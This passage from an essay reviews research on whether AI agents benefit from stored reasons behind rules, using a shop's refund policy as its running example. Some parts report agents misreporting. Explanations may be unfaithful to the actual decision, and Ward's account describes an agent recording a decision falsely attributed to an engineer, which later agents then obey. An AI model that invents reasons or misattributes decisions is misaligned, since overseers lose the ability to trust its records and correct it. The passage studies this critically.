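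This is encouraging, but the evidence is slight. It comes from a handful of tasks in one project, and Codex showed no such saving. Khatri noticed the pattern only when looking through the data afterwards. An instruction to avoid the full suite, with no reason given, might have worked just as well. The change also affected only how the agent worked, not whether it succeeded.

Context can evidently reduce or increase an agent's work. Handoff notes saved work because they contained answers that the second agent would otherwise have had to find. The context files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues added work because they included instructions to run tests and checks, and they mostly repeated information that was easy to find. Khatri also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which context files made agents work faster and write less text. A record of reasons might likewise save the shop's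 agent from investigating the two-day hold again, or make it spend longer considering a routine refund.

### Separating the contents of a context file

Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, varied the contents of context files systematically. They chose five small Python libraries and had a language model write context files about them, using every combination of five categories:

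- an overview of the project;
- descriptions of its functions;
- implementation details, such as algorithms and design patterns;
- testing methods;
- steps for rebuilding the library.

An agent then had to recreate the library in a folder containing only one of these files. This is close to the situation Naur worried about, where there is documentation but nobody to ask. GPT-5.4 rebuilt about 13% of the libraries well enough to pass all the original tests. Gemma 4 never did, although most of its code compiled. Passing the tests doesn't show that GPT-5.4 had a theory of the program in Naur's sense, and the libraries were deliberately simple.

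Including more categories in the files did not reliably help. When the files included rebuilding steps, 16.25% of GPT-5.4's libraries passed every test, the highest rate for any category. When they included implementation details, only 6.25% passed, which implies about 20% for files without them. It is surprising that files without these details did so much better, but the comparison is based on 20 successful libraries and one run per file. Some generated files also included material from categories they were supposed to omit.

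None of the five categories covers the reasons for a design. Implementation details come closest, since a design pattern may suggest the problem it was meant to solve, but a description of the pattern doesn't include the developers' reasons for choosing it. Polandra and colleagues also couldn't measure the value of having a context file at all, because the agents had no other information about the library and every condition included a file.

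### Lessons stored with conditions of use

A memory can contain a lesson from earlier work and the circumstances in which it applies, rather than a reason. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, an October preprint, Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in teams of agents with different roles. Each memory in their system, DiscernMem, belongs to one role and contains a rule, conditions for using it and conditions for avoiding it. In their example, a rule for repairing code suits a bug in the program but not a fault in the environment where the tests run.

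The system estimates a rule's effect by having the whole team repeat a task twice, once with only that rule in memory and once with no memories at all:

Δ(q) = s(q; m) − s(q; ∅)

Here s is the team's score on task q, m is the memory and ∅ means the team has no memory. If the rule lowers the score, a language model first checks whether the situation met the conditions for using the rule. If it didn't, the system keeps the rule's wording and may add a condition under which the rule should not be used. If it did, the model looks for a specific defect in the rule, such as a missing step. The system then proposes a correction and tests it on the current task and some earlier ones before accepting it.

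Hao and colleagues tested the system with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on question answering, coding and planning. Across three ways of organising the team, average scores were 56.9 to 59.7 with the system and 42.5 to 46.0 without memory. The system scored 0.5 to 4.3 points higher than the best earlier memory systems.

The conditions seem to account for little of this. A version that hid them from the agents and stopped using them in retrieval scored 1.75 points lower on planning and 1.15 points lower on coding. Even these small losses may have another cause, because that version also stopped restricting each memory to its own role.

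An agent can follow a condition of use without knowing the reason behind it. Suppose the shop's agent pays two separate $150 claims on one order and the shop loses the money. DiscernMem might then add a condition against relying on the $200 limit when a customer has another claim on the same order. The agent would handle the next such case correctly, but it still wouldn't know why the managers cared. If it had been given their reason, it might have handled the first case correctly too.

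To learn such conditions, the agent must also repeat tasks and compare the scores. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible actions don't provide this kind of evidence, which rules out practising on real refunds. Their system also can't remove a condition for avoiding a rule, even if later cases show that the condition was too broad. Without a stored reason, a person who wanted to correct the condition would have to work out why it was added.

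### A football manager's notebook

In another benchmark, *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 15 language models each managed an imaginary football club for 20 simulated years. The game pauses for decisions 340 to 400 times, and every pause begins a new conversation. The software supplies current facts and an archive of past results and transfers. The model sees its earlier plans and reasons, such as why it bought a certain player, only if it wrote them in a notebook that it is shown at each pause.

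Claude Opus 4.8 didn't follow its own good advice in a game where the models competed against one another. In year 10, it noted that it should spend idle cash on better players. In year 19, it noted that its reserves counted for less in the scoring and that it should spend them on young players. This time it had written down both the policy and a reason for it, yet it ended the game with about 2,100 million in unspent cash. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same kind of error at poker.

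The winner, Claude Fable 5, kept a single plan throughout and revised it as the game went on. In a separate set of games against scripted opponents, the researchers measured how similar each notebook's text stayed from one season to the next, on a scale from 0 (completely rewritten) to 1 (unchanged). Fable scored 0.39. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91 because it kept adding entries until old material made the current situation hard to find. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.20 and rewrote so much that its plans didn't last long enough to carry out.

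A notebook could plausibly fail in these ways, but the measure explains little about who won. GPT-5.6 Sol finished fourth out of 15 in the games against scripted opponents, while Haiku, whose score of 0.31 was close to Fable's, came last. The models also differ in many ways besides how they keep notes. A better test would have one model play the same game with its notebook intact and with the reasons deleted, but Wang and colleagues did not run that test.

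### The same rule with two different reasons

The most direct test would compare how agents perform when given the same record with and without its reasons, on tasks where following the rule literally would be a mistake. Lore's proposed trial would not isolate the effect of the reasons, because its records also contain a lot of other information.

A small change to the method in *Handoff Debt* could test this. Two agents would take over the same files with the same structured notes, but one agent's notes would also explain why the first agent had abandoned an approach. For example, the first agent might have tried a faster way of saving data and found that it corrupted a few unusual files. An agent without the explanation might well try the faster way again and pass the obvious tests. Researchers could record how often each agent returned to the abandoned approach, how much work it did, and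 whether its final program handled the unusual files. The returns to the abandoned approach and the handling of unusual files would show whether reasons improve the result, and the amount of work would show whether they only save effort.

The strongest test for a policy would give agents the same rule with different reasons. Suppose all the agents are told that large refunds need approval. Half learn that this is because the shop loses money to fraud and can't get it back. The others learn that it's because the accounting software rejects any single payment above $200 unless a manager enters a code. The right action would then differ between the two groups.

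| Request | If the reason is fraud | If the reason is the software |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $300 | Ask a manager | Ask a manager |
| Two $150 claims on the same order | Ask a manager | Pay both |
| Two $150 claims on unrelated orders | Pay both | Pay both |
| A $300 refund for a regular customer who pleads for speed | Ask a manager | Ask a manager |

An agent that uses the reason can reliably get the second row right in both groups, but an agent that sees only the rule can't, because it has no information that distinguishes the two groups. The third row would identify agents that had merely become more cautious and sent every pair of claims to a manager. The last row would show whether the reasons led agents to make unjustified exceptions.

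Some agents in the test should get extra rules instead of reasons, because extra rules worked about as well as reasons in the SIGMA training study. The person writing the rules must not see the test cases, or they could include the answers. If the extra rules then did as well as the reasons on requests their author hadn't foreseen, the shop would have little cause to give its agent the minutes.

The test would have to be much larger than most experiments so far. Khatri estimates that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with 80% probability would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks, and that repeating the same few tasks more often would barely help. A study of refunds would therefore need many kinds of rules and requests, because a hundred versions of the split refund would mostly test whether agents could handle that one trick.

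## Can reasons be written down without being lost or invented?

Any test of whether reasons help agents needs true reasons, and so does the shop if it decides to give its agent the minutes. Somebody has to write down the managers' actual reasons accurately. Design teams struggled for decades to get anyone to write reasons down. Agents write quickly and cheaply, but they can also produce a convincing reason that nobody ever had.

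### The writer does the work and someone else benefits

Formats such as IBIS and QOC gave teams a way to record their reasons. Dutoit, McCall and colleagues report in *Rationale Management in Software Engineering* that several approaches to recording rationale had worked in selected projects, but that the practice had not become widespread.

Grudin's *Why CSCW Applications Fail* offers a likely explanation. It argues that software for groups of people working together tends to fail when the people who must do extra work for it aren't the ones who benefit. Decision records have the same problem. A manager who spends half an hour writing one already knows why the $200 limit exists, and the record helps a new employee or an agent a year later.

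Even willing writers can't record every reason, because, as Horner and Atwood point out in *Design Rationale*, nobody can analyse every possible design issue and the context of a design keeps changing. The shop's managers, for example, could hardly have recorded their view of store credit if the shop didn't offer any. Shipman and McCall (1997, online 2009), in *Integrating different perspectives on design rationale*, wanted rationale to emerge from designers' ordinary communication, which might spare them from taking separate notes.

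A written account can also be tidier than the thinking behind it. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements accepted that no real team derives a program step by step from its requirements, but they advised teams to write their documents as if they had. They also wanted teams to record the alternatives they rejected. Such an account would serve the shop's agent well, provided the managers really held each reason in it.

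An agent can write a page in seconds, so the time spent writing hardly matters any more. But the agent must first know the reasons, and researchers have tested two ways it can get them. If it did the work itself, it can write down what it learned. Otherwise it has to reconstruct the reasons from transcripts, messages or code.

### Eight lives and a 300-character note

In the preprint *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much of what agents learn survives in their notes. The experiment used 56 small text games, or "worlds", with hidden rules.

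In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate the correct dial settings. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has made one further move. If the player takes three moves without completing the operation, everything stops. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. An attempt, called a life, ends when the player reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops the game. The score is the number of progress marks reached, from 0 to 5.

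Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, so an agent can reuse the rules but not a memorised route. Each world also has a designer's note that gives all the rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and 0.6% without it, so even a fairly weak model can use rules written this briefly.

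Liu compared two ways of playing eight lives. In one, a single agent played all eight and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each. Each received only its predecessor's note of up to 300 characters, and wrote a new note after its own life. The table shows average scores, which for the single agent and the chain cover lives five to eight.

| Model | No information | Chain with notes | One agent | Designer's note | Share of learning lost |
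|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

The last column is (M − R) / (M − S), where M is the single agent's score, R is the chain's score and S is the score with no information. Having a history raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 2.45 marks, and 0.64 of those were lost when the history was passed on through notes. In its eighth life, a chain scored about as well as the single agent had after four lives. For the two models with the slowest chains, the equivalent was two and a half to three lives.

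The loss was larger in worlds that were harder for the model. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds where the single agent reached the goal within two lives, and 1.01 marks in the 23 worlds where the agent needed more than four lives or never reached the goal. If an agent can work out the rules in one life, its note only has to contain the answer.

### Notes written from other notes

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. A new agent plays each life, only 300 characters pass between agents, and each writer has seen just one life and the previous note. Liu separated these effects by adding two more chains. In one, every new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, with an average score of F. In the other, players still received 300 characters, but the writer of each note could read the complete record. Call that score C. The loss then splits into three parts:

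M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The table gives each part in marks, for the ten worlds in which each model lost most.

| Source of the loss | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent plays each life (M − F) | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| The writer compresses the full record (F − C) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Each note builds on the last note (C − R) | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |

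Letting the writer read the full record recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol, but only 40% for Terra, which was worse at summarising a full record. These shares may be somewhat high, because the chain's poor results in the ten worlds may have been partly bad luck. Across all 56 worlds, the change recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol had lost, or about 61%.

New agents that read the record, which contained only the screens and the actions and not the agents' reasoning, did about as well as the agent that had played every life. At least in these small worlds, an agent could rebuild an understanding from evidence, which Naur considered close to impossible with documents alone.

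Telling the writers to write better notes did not help much. In its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's chain scored as follows.

| What changed | Length of note | Average marks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 characters | 1.65 |
| Writer revises the old note | 300 characters | 1.98 |
| Writer keeps a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 characters | 1.57 |
| Writer reads the full record | 300 characters | 3.47 |
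| Nothing | 1,500 characters | 3.83 |
| Writer marks what it verified and what it can't explain | 1,500 characters | 3.49 |

A longer note seems to work because it has room for observations as well as conclusions. Doubling the length again to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

Liu also had a model grade the notes against the list of true rules. When one of Sol's notes had a rule right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. When a rule was missing, it was added in the next note only 14% of the time. In the ten worst worlds, about 65% of the text described events in a single game, 18% was false, and only 16% gave true rules that held in every game. Liu's explanation is that a rule that takes several lives to discover starts as scattered observations, which the writer leaves out without knowing they matter, so no later agent can put them together.

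Something similar could happen at the shop. Suppose fraudulent claims tend to arrive within an hour of delivery, and each agent session handles one claim and leaves a short note for the next. An agent might write "paid $90 for a broken lamp" and omit the time. After a hundred claims, nobody could find the pattern in the notes, although it would be plain in the shop's records. Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. But on a long project, the record may be too large for one agent to read.

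These results come from artificial games and models from two providers. *Handoff Debt* found smaller gains in success from the full log, but its second agent already had a description of the task. People may also lose less than models do. In the human experiment that inspired the design, chains of players who left each other messages did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives.

The larger difference for the shop is that an agent can rediscover a game's rules by playing, but it needs a record of the managers' discussion to learn why they rejected the two-day hold.

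### Turning a meeting into a decision record

If the managers had recorded their meeting, an agent could have written the minutes. da Silva and Gama (2026), in *GADR*, tested a system that turns meeting transcripts into architecture decision records in Nygard's format. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, works through several steps:

1. It translates the transcript into English if necessary.
2. It lists possible decisions, with their reasons and any rejected alternatives.
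3. It criticises the list, looking for overlaps, omissions and items that aren't design decisions, and then revises it.
4. It searches the web and a collection of records from other projects for related technical information.
5. It writes a record for each decision.

The study used five transcripts, four from student projects and one from a meeting of senior researchers. Four experienced software architects found 23 decisions in the transcripts. The system produced 17 records, which covered about 18 of the 23. Participants agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 ratings and found the record clear and complete in 51.

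The errors are more worrying than the five omissions. The system sometimes recorded a tentative idea as an accepted decision. In one student project, it treated a cloud service as a rejected alternative when the discussion had been tentative. For an online game, it wrote that the network had to support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had mentioned these figures at the meeting, and da Silva and Gama traced them to another project's decision record that the system had retrieved.

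One manager at the shop might say, "We could always hold refunds for two days", and the others might move on without answering. If the minutes listed the hold as rejected, an agent asked to reduce fraud would skip an option that nobody had evaluated. If the system also copied a fraud rate from another company, the shop's agent would have a precise but false premise for the refund rule.

The figure of 18 out of 23 also counts decisions, so it doesn't show how often the recorded reasons were right. Da Silva and Gama treat the records as drafts for people to review, and expect reviewing them to take less effort than writing them. But the system's longer records took more effort to review, and someone who wasn't at the meeting would have to go back to the transcript. So Grudin's problem may return in a milder form, with the managers checking records for other people's benefit.

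### How much of the rationale survives in a code project?

Most past decisions have no transcript. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026), Sun, Saha and colleagues looked for the reasons behind 63 code changes in five well-known open-source Java projects. For each change, they collected the commit message, code comments, and any related problem reports and review discussions. Two researchers then read 2,602 sentences and labelled those that gave part of the rationale.

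| Part of the rationale | Changes where the researchers found it | Found in the commit message |
|---|---|---|
| What the change should achieve | 61 of 63 | 60 |
| Why the project needed it | 34 of 63 | 10 |
| Alternatives that developers discussed but did not use | 9 of 63 | 0 |
| Constraints on the solution | 0 of 63 | 0 |

For almost half the changes, the researchers found no explanation of why the project needed them. Rejected alternatives and constraints, two of the main fields in the Lore protocol, never appeared in commit messages. Developers may have discussed some of these reasons in emails or chats, which the study did not include. They may also have had little to record, since a simple correction doesn't always have a serious alternative.

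When the reasons exist, they can be scattered across several documents. One change to OkHttp, a networking library, had the message "Dropping ALPN support". Other documents explained that the feature could crash programs on some versions of Android and included the workarounds developers had considered.

Sun and colleagues then built Argus, which automates this search. A language model labels the relevant sentences and then summarises them. On 50 of the changes, Argus found 93.2% of the labels the researchers assigned, but only 51.4% of its own labels were correct. It did much worse at labelling alternatives, with eight correct labels and 44 wrong ones.

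These mistakes carried over into the summaries. The researchers scored 14 summaries of alternatives, and for nine of them, the documents contained no alternatives. Similarly, for nine of 33 summaries of why a change was necessary, the documents gave no such reason.

One of the wrong labels came from a discussion about the Spring Boot framework. A developer suggested "another option", which the team adopted, but Argus labelled it as an alternative the team had not used. An agent that relied on this label would treat the project's own design as a rejected alternative.

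Newer models still made errors. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2 produced 224 wrong labels and Gemini 3 Flash 402, compared with 155 for the older model the researchers had used to develop the prompt. After they adapted the prompt to GPT-5.2, its errors fell to 146. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning models may infer more than a sentence states. This would be a particular risk with reasons, because a model with extensive knowledge of software can usually produce a plausible one.

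In a separate study, 12 programmers found Argus's summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar changes. But people who don't know the history of a change can't easily tell when a reason for it is invented.

### Asking a model what it assumed

An agent can also leave reasons out of its own work. If a developer asks for a login system without specifying how to store passwords, the model has to choose a method and may not mention the choice. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls this an implicit assumption. The request doesn't state it, the code depends on it, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but changed how the program behaves. In Wu's example, the code hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated method that passes ordinary tests but isn't secure.

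AssumptionMiner gives a model the request and the finished code, and prompts it to list every design choice that the request didn't require. For each choice, the model records a description, realistic alternatives, its confidence and a "rationale". The system also links each choice to lines of code, so a developer can change the choice and have the model rewrite only those lines.

Wu tested this on 180 programming tasks with 676 listed assumptions. The score, F₁, combines precision P (the share of the system's entries that match the list) with recall R (the share of the list that the system finds):

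F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Two open models together scored 0.816 when an entry only had to share a category, such as security or error handling, with one on the list. The score fell to 0.66 when the entry had to describe the same decision. The system also invented assumptions. In one case, it listed a rule, absent from the code, that login tokens expire after an hour.

GPT-4o wrote the original list, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. Two developers checked 111 of the entries and removed two, which suggests most of the assumptions were real. A reviewer can check any of them against the code.

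AssumptionMiner defines the "rationale" field as the reason the model made a choice, but the scores don't measure whether that reason is correct. The model that fills in the field sees only the request and the code, so it has to guess, as an outside reviewer would. If the entry reads "MD5 was chosen for speed", the code can't confirm that speed played any part. Wu leaves open why a model makes a particular assumption.

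### Reasons that did not produce the decision

A stated reason is faithful if it contributed to the decision. Language models generate their explanations in much the same way as any other text, so an explanation can be fluent and sensible without being faithful. Suppose the shop's agent sends a $300 claim for a damaged order to a manager and writes "large refunds attract fraud" in its notes. It may have sent the claim only because it sends every complaint about damaged goods to a manager. If so, someone who read the note would wrongly expect the agent to pay a $50 claim for a damaged order without asking.

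Experiments by Sadhu and colleagues show how easily this could happen, since deleting the governing rule seldom changed a model's verdict. If those models had cited the rule in a written explanation, they would often have cited a text that did not affect the verdict. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not measure whether explanations were faithful.

A recorded reason can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning it isn't what led to the decision. "We can't get a completed refund back" was a good argument for the approval rule whether or not it persuaded the managers. An agent can check it against the provider's terms and apply it to new cases. Faithfulness matters more when the record describes who made the decision, what they rejected and what would have changed their minds. A later agent can't check these claims independently, and it may treat them as instructions.

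Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, gives an example from a workplace where agents share a store of documents. Ward, an engineer, was reading an agent's reasoning as it worked and saw it following a decision attributed to him. He had never made that decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had apparently written it into a document. Ward says this has happened a few times, and that agents stop questioning a bad decision once it has his name on it.

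This is one person's account, and Ward doesn't know how often he has missed such entries. Still, it shows how a false attribution can do more harm than a missing one. The refund rule's full record has an entry for who made the decision, and its final entry is an instruction to keep applying the rule until the managers change it. Both are sensible if the managers made the decision. But if an agent invented the rule and filled in the managers' names, the same entries would help keep the mistaken rule in use.

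Requiring an agent to fill in every field probably makes this worse, because a blank looks like a failure. The shop could allow "not recorded" and require each reason to include a pointer to the sentence in the transcript that supports it. Such a pointer would have exposed the borrowed user numbers in the game project's record. It wouldn't prove that a reason influenced the managers, but it would at least show that someone said it.

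### How much harm do false reasons do?

The value of a stored reason depends on how often such reasons are true and on what happens when they aren't. Let p be the probability that a reason is true, B the benefit of a true one and H the harm from a false one. Leaving aside the cost of writing and checking, storing reasons is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)H, which means p > H / (B + H)

If a true reason saves the shop $10 on average and a false one costs it $30, more than 75% of the reasons have to be true for the shop to save money overall. Argus's summaries of alternatives would fall well short, since at most five of the 14 described real alternatives. Its summaries of why a change was necessary would fall just short, since at most 24 of the 33 (73%) were true. However, the dollar figures are invented, and none of these studies measured B or H.

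Researchers could estimate p by staging meetings. They would give each participant private reasons for preferring one option, record the discussion, and ask the participants afterwards what had persuaded them. Agents would write decision records from the transcripts. Independent graders would count how many of the recorded reasons came up in the meeting, how many had persuaded someone, and how many the agents had invented. The estimate would still be imperfect, because people don't always know what persuaded them.

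Agents' own reasons are easier to test, because researchers can run the same decision again. If an agent writes that it asked for approval because refunds are irreversible, researchers can change the provider's terms in its input to make refunds reversible and see whether it still asks. They should also change details that the agent didn't mention, such as the type of product. An explanation is suspect if changing the stated reason has no effect while changing an unmentioned detail reverses the decision. Each version needs several runs, since an agent's decision sometimes varies by chance.

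To estimate B and H, other agents would handle refunds with the rule alone, the rule and its true reasons, or the rule and its true reasons with one false reason mixed in. The false reason should sometimes carry the managers' names and sometimes a label such as "inferred by an agent". If the label leads agents to check the false reason without ignoring the true ones, the shop could safely keep more of what its agents write. If the managers' names make agents follow a reason that the provider's terms plainly contradict, only the managers should be able to add their names to a record.

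## Do stored reasons reveal what has gone out of date?

Even if the managers' record is accurate and they really held every reason in it, it can mislead the shop's agent once circumstances change. The provider's email about reversible refunds mentions payouts and merchants, while a customer's request mentions a damaged order and $300. A search may therefore never bring the email and the refund rule into the same context window, in which case no agent can notice that the email undermines the rule.

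Dependency links between rules and their stored reasons are meant to solve this problem. Several groups tested the idea in 2026, mostly on invented cases, and most of the tests appear in preprints.

### A revoked key

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tests this question most directly. In its main example, an agent helps a user publish software. In the first session, the user pastes in a list of components. The library grouse v2 uses a model called aspen v3, which is signed with the key onyx v4. The agent runs a verification tool on all three, they pass, and its memory stores the results. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that onyx v4 has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2.

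The library no longer passes because it depends on the model, which depends on the key. But the notice was only about the key, and the request is only about the library. The agent's memory returns the record that grouse v2 passed, which was true when written, and the agent publishes the library without checking it again.

A version v passes at time t only if nothing is wrong with v itself and everything it rests on also passes:

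passₜ(v) = ownₜ(v) ∧ passₜ(u₁) ∧ … ∧ passₜ(uₙ)

Here ownₜ(v) means that nobody has revoked or withdrawn v itself, u₁ to uₙ are the versions it rests on, and ∧ means "and". So if one version fails, every version that rests on it fails too.

The FALLOUT benchmark generates histories of this kind. The main test has 60 simulated worlds, set in software, research and manufacturing, with 24 to 33 sessions each. Every memory system receives the same conversations. An agent running GPT-6 Luna then decides whether to publish each of 2,903 objects. It can verify any object at a cost, but its instructions are to reuse whatever its memory already establishes.

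With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the objects that had failed because a premise upstream had failed. The rate was 55% when that premise was one link away and 71% when it was at least three links away. When the object itself had failed, the rate was only about 1%, because the notice and the stored record were about the same object.

### Could a better reader avoid the mistake?

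Wang and colleagues argue that no reader can tell what has gone out of date if the evidence is out of view. Imagine two stores that are identical except that one contains a record that the key was revoked. If a request retrieves the same records from both, and none of them concerns the key, the agent gets the same input in both cases. It must then make the same decision, or choose with the same odds, even though it should hold back if the key was revoked and publish if it wasn't. A more capable model can't tell the cases apart either without running the verification again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

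The results fit this argument. The agent judged some failing objects from an outdated record alone. It published 645 of the 657 for which the context window held no record of the failed premise. It also published 199 of the 318 for which such a record was in view, and a better reader could have helped with those. Showing the whole store to both the model that writes the memory and the agent that reads it reduced the overall rate from 62% to 25%. The model ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made chains harder to follow.

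The argument also applies only to what an agent can decide before it uses a tool. An agent might find the revoked key if it searched its memory for everything grouse v2 depends on, but the stored record gives it no reason to do so.

### Do models notice when both texts are in view?

*STALE*, a preprint from May, tests whether models recognise that a memory is no longer valid. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then test a model in three ways:

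- They ask directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- They make a request that takes the cycling for granted, such as a plan for maintaining the bike.
- They make a request that mentions neither fact but depends on the injury, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The best model tested got 55.2% right overall. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when it was built into the request. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models may do better. Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one example, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a person might reasonably ask whether the user was on holiday.

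Models can answer with old information even when the contradiction is explicit. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 33 correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 65. Every new error was the old value.

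However, the old values often matched general knowledge. One current "fact" was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the models may have preferred Beaumarchais because they had learned in training that he wrote it. The experiment shows that models can choose an outdated statement over a current one, but not that they do so because of its age.

### When memory is worse than no memory

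An agent that keeps every record can perform worse than one with no memory. In the August preprint *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated a series of tasks in which the right choice of tool changed partway through. After a full reversal, an agent with append-only memory, which adds records but never retires any, succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory.

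The preprint gives a simple condition for this. Let ξ be the probability that memory returns an outdated record, η the probability that the agent follows it, and b the benefit of the records that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good if

ξη > b

If an agent retrieves outdated records in half of its tasks and follows them 60% of the time, they cause errors in 30% of tasks. The memory is then worth having only if the correct records raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points.

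TEPA, the system in the preprint, gives each record a key for its subject. When enough new results with the same key contradict a record, TEPA retires it to an archive. It succeeded on 95.0% of tasks in the reversal test. However, these tests used fixed programs instead of a language model, so they don't measure how often a real agent would follow old advice. In a separate test, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about changing facts, TEPA and simply overwriting the old value both scored 89.0%, while append-only memory scored 58.3%.

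Retiring records by subject wouldn't help with the refund rule. The email is about the provider's terms and the rule is about approvals, so they would have different keys. TEPA also learns from failed actions, but an unnecessary request for approval doesn't look like a failure to the agent.

### What Tether writes and withdraws

Tether, the system Wang and colleagues tested on FALLOUT, adds one field to a memory of separate facts. When the memory records that an object passed, this field lists the exact versions the verdict depends on. A language model writes the list right after the session, when the relevant component list is usually still in the conversation.

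The links come into use when the agent later asks about the object:

1. Tether retrieves the same records as a plain memory would.
2. It follows the links from each passing verdict through the whole store, including records outside the context window.
3. If anything upstream has failed, has no settled verdict or has a newer version on record, Tether shows the verdict to the agent as "not established".
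4. The agent verifies the object again before it publishes.

The verdict on grouse v2 links to aspen v3, which links to onyx v4, so the library's record no longer shows a pass. The agent doesn't see these links or learn why the verdict changed. Following the links requires no language model calls and takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per request on average. This method is essentially truth maintenance, except that a language model writes the justifications.

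The table shows how often the agent published objects with a failed premise upstream, and how many verifications it ran per object overall.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent checks everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, all verdicts withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
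| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than checking everything. The saving came from unaffected objects, where the agent made only 15 checks for every 100 objects it had to decide on. Graphiti, a system that tracks how facts change over time, retires a fact when a newer one contradicts it, but a revoked key doesn't contradict a record that a library passed. With Graphiti and A-Mem, the agent avoided most mistakes by rechecking nearly everything. Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32% more checks.

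The researchers also tried showing the agent the records upstream of each verdict and letting it judge for itself. It published 2.6% of the failing objects and ran slightly fewer checks than with Tether, but read 55% more text. The agent made good use of the premises, which is encouraging for people who want agents to see reasons. But those records could also include the notice of the failure, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the reasons from the benefit of being told about the failure.

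### Links that arrive too late

These results rely on the user stating what an object depends on in the same message that asks for it to be verified. In the main test, the user did this, and the model captured 99.8% of the links. In a smaller test with 20 worlds, the user sometimes gave this information in a separate session.

| When the user stated the relations | Links captured | Failing objects published |
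|---|---|---|
| Same session as the verification | 100% | 0.6% |
| An earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| A later session | 66% | 22.1% |

The agent published one of 370 failing objects when Tether had every link in the chain, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The method is therefore about as reliable as its links, and a longer chain has more links that could be missing. The 22.1% figure comes from only a few worlds, so the true rate could be quite different.

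When a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as both memory writer and agent, the share of failing objects that got through rose to 30%, because the model missed links or failed to record that a premise had failed. Wang and colleagues advise that the agent verify everything if links are incomplete and even one failure would be unacceptable.

The shop's situation is closer to the case with separate sessions, because the managers discussed irreversible refunds at a meeting, the provider's terms are in a contract, and the policy is in a third document. A system that had only the policy when it stored the rule would have no premise to link it to.

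Tether also withdraws too many records. It treats any newer version of a premise as a reason to check again, so it withdrew 9.6% of the passing records that were still correct. A successful check doesn't clear the warning, which returns every time the agent reads the record. Suppose 20 of the shop's rules cite the provider's terms, and the provider issues a new version every month. A warning for each rule would mean 240 reviews a year, even if only one revision mattered. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take the managers 60 hours.

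### Does the rule have another reason?

A rule can still hold after one of its premises fails. In the example with the shop's insurer, Tether would withdraw the rule even though the insurer still requires it, because Tether treats every listed premise as necessary.

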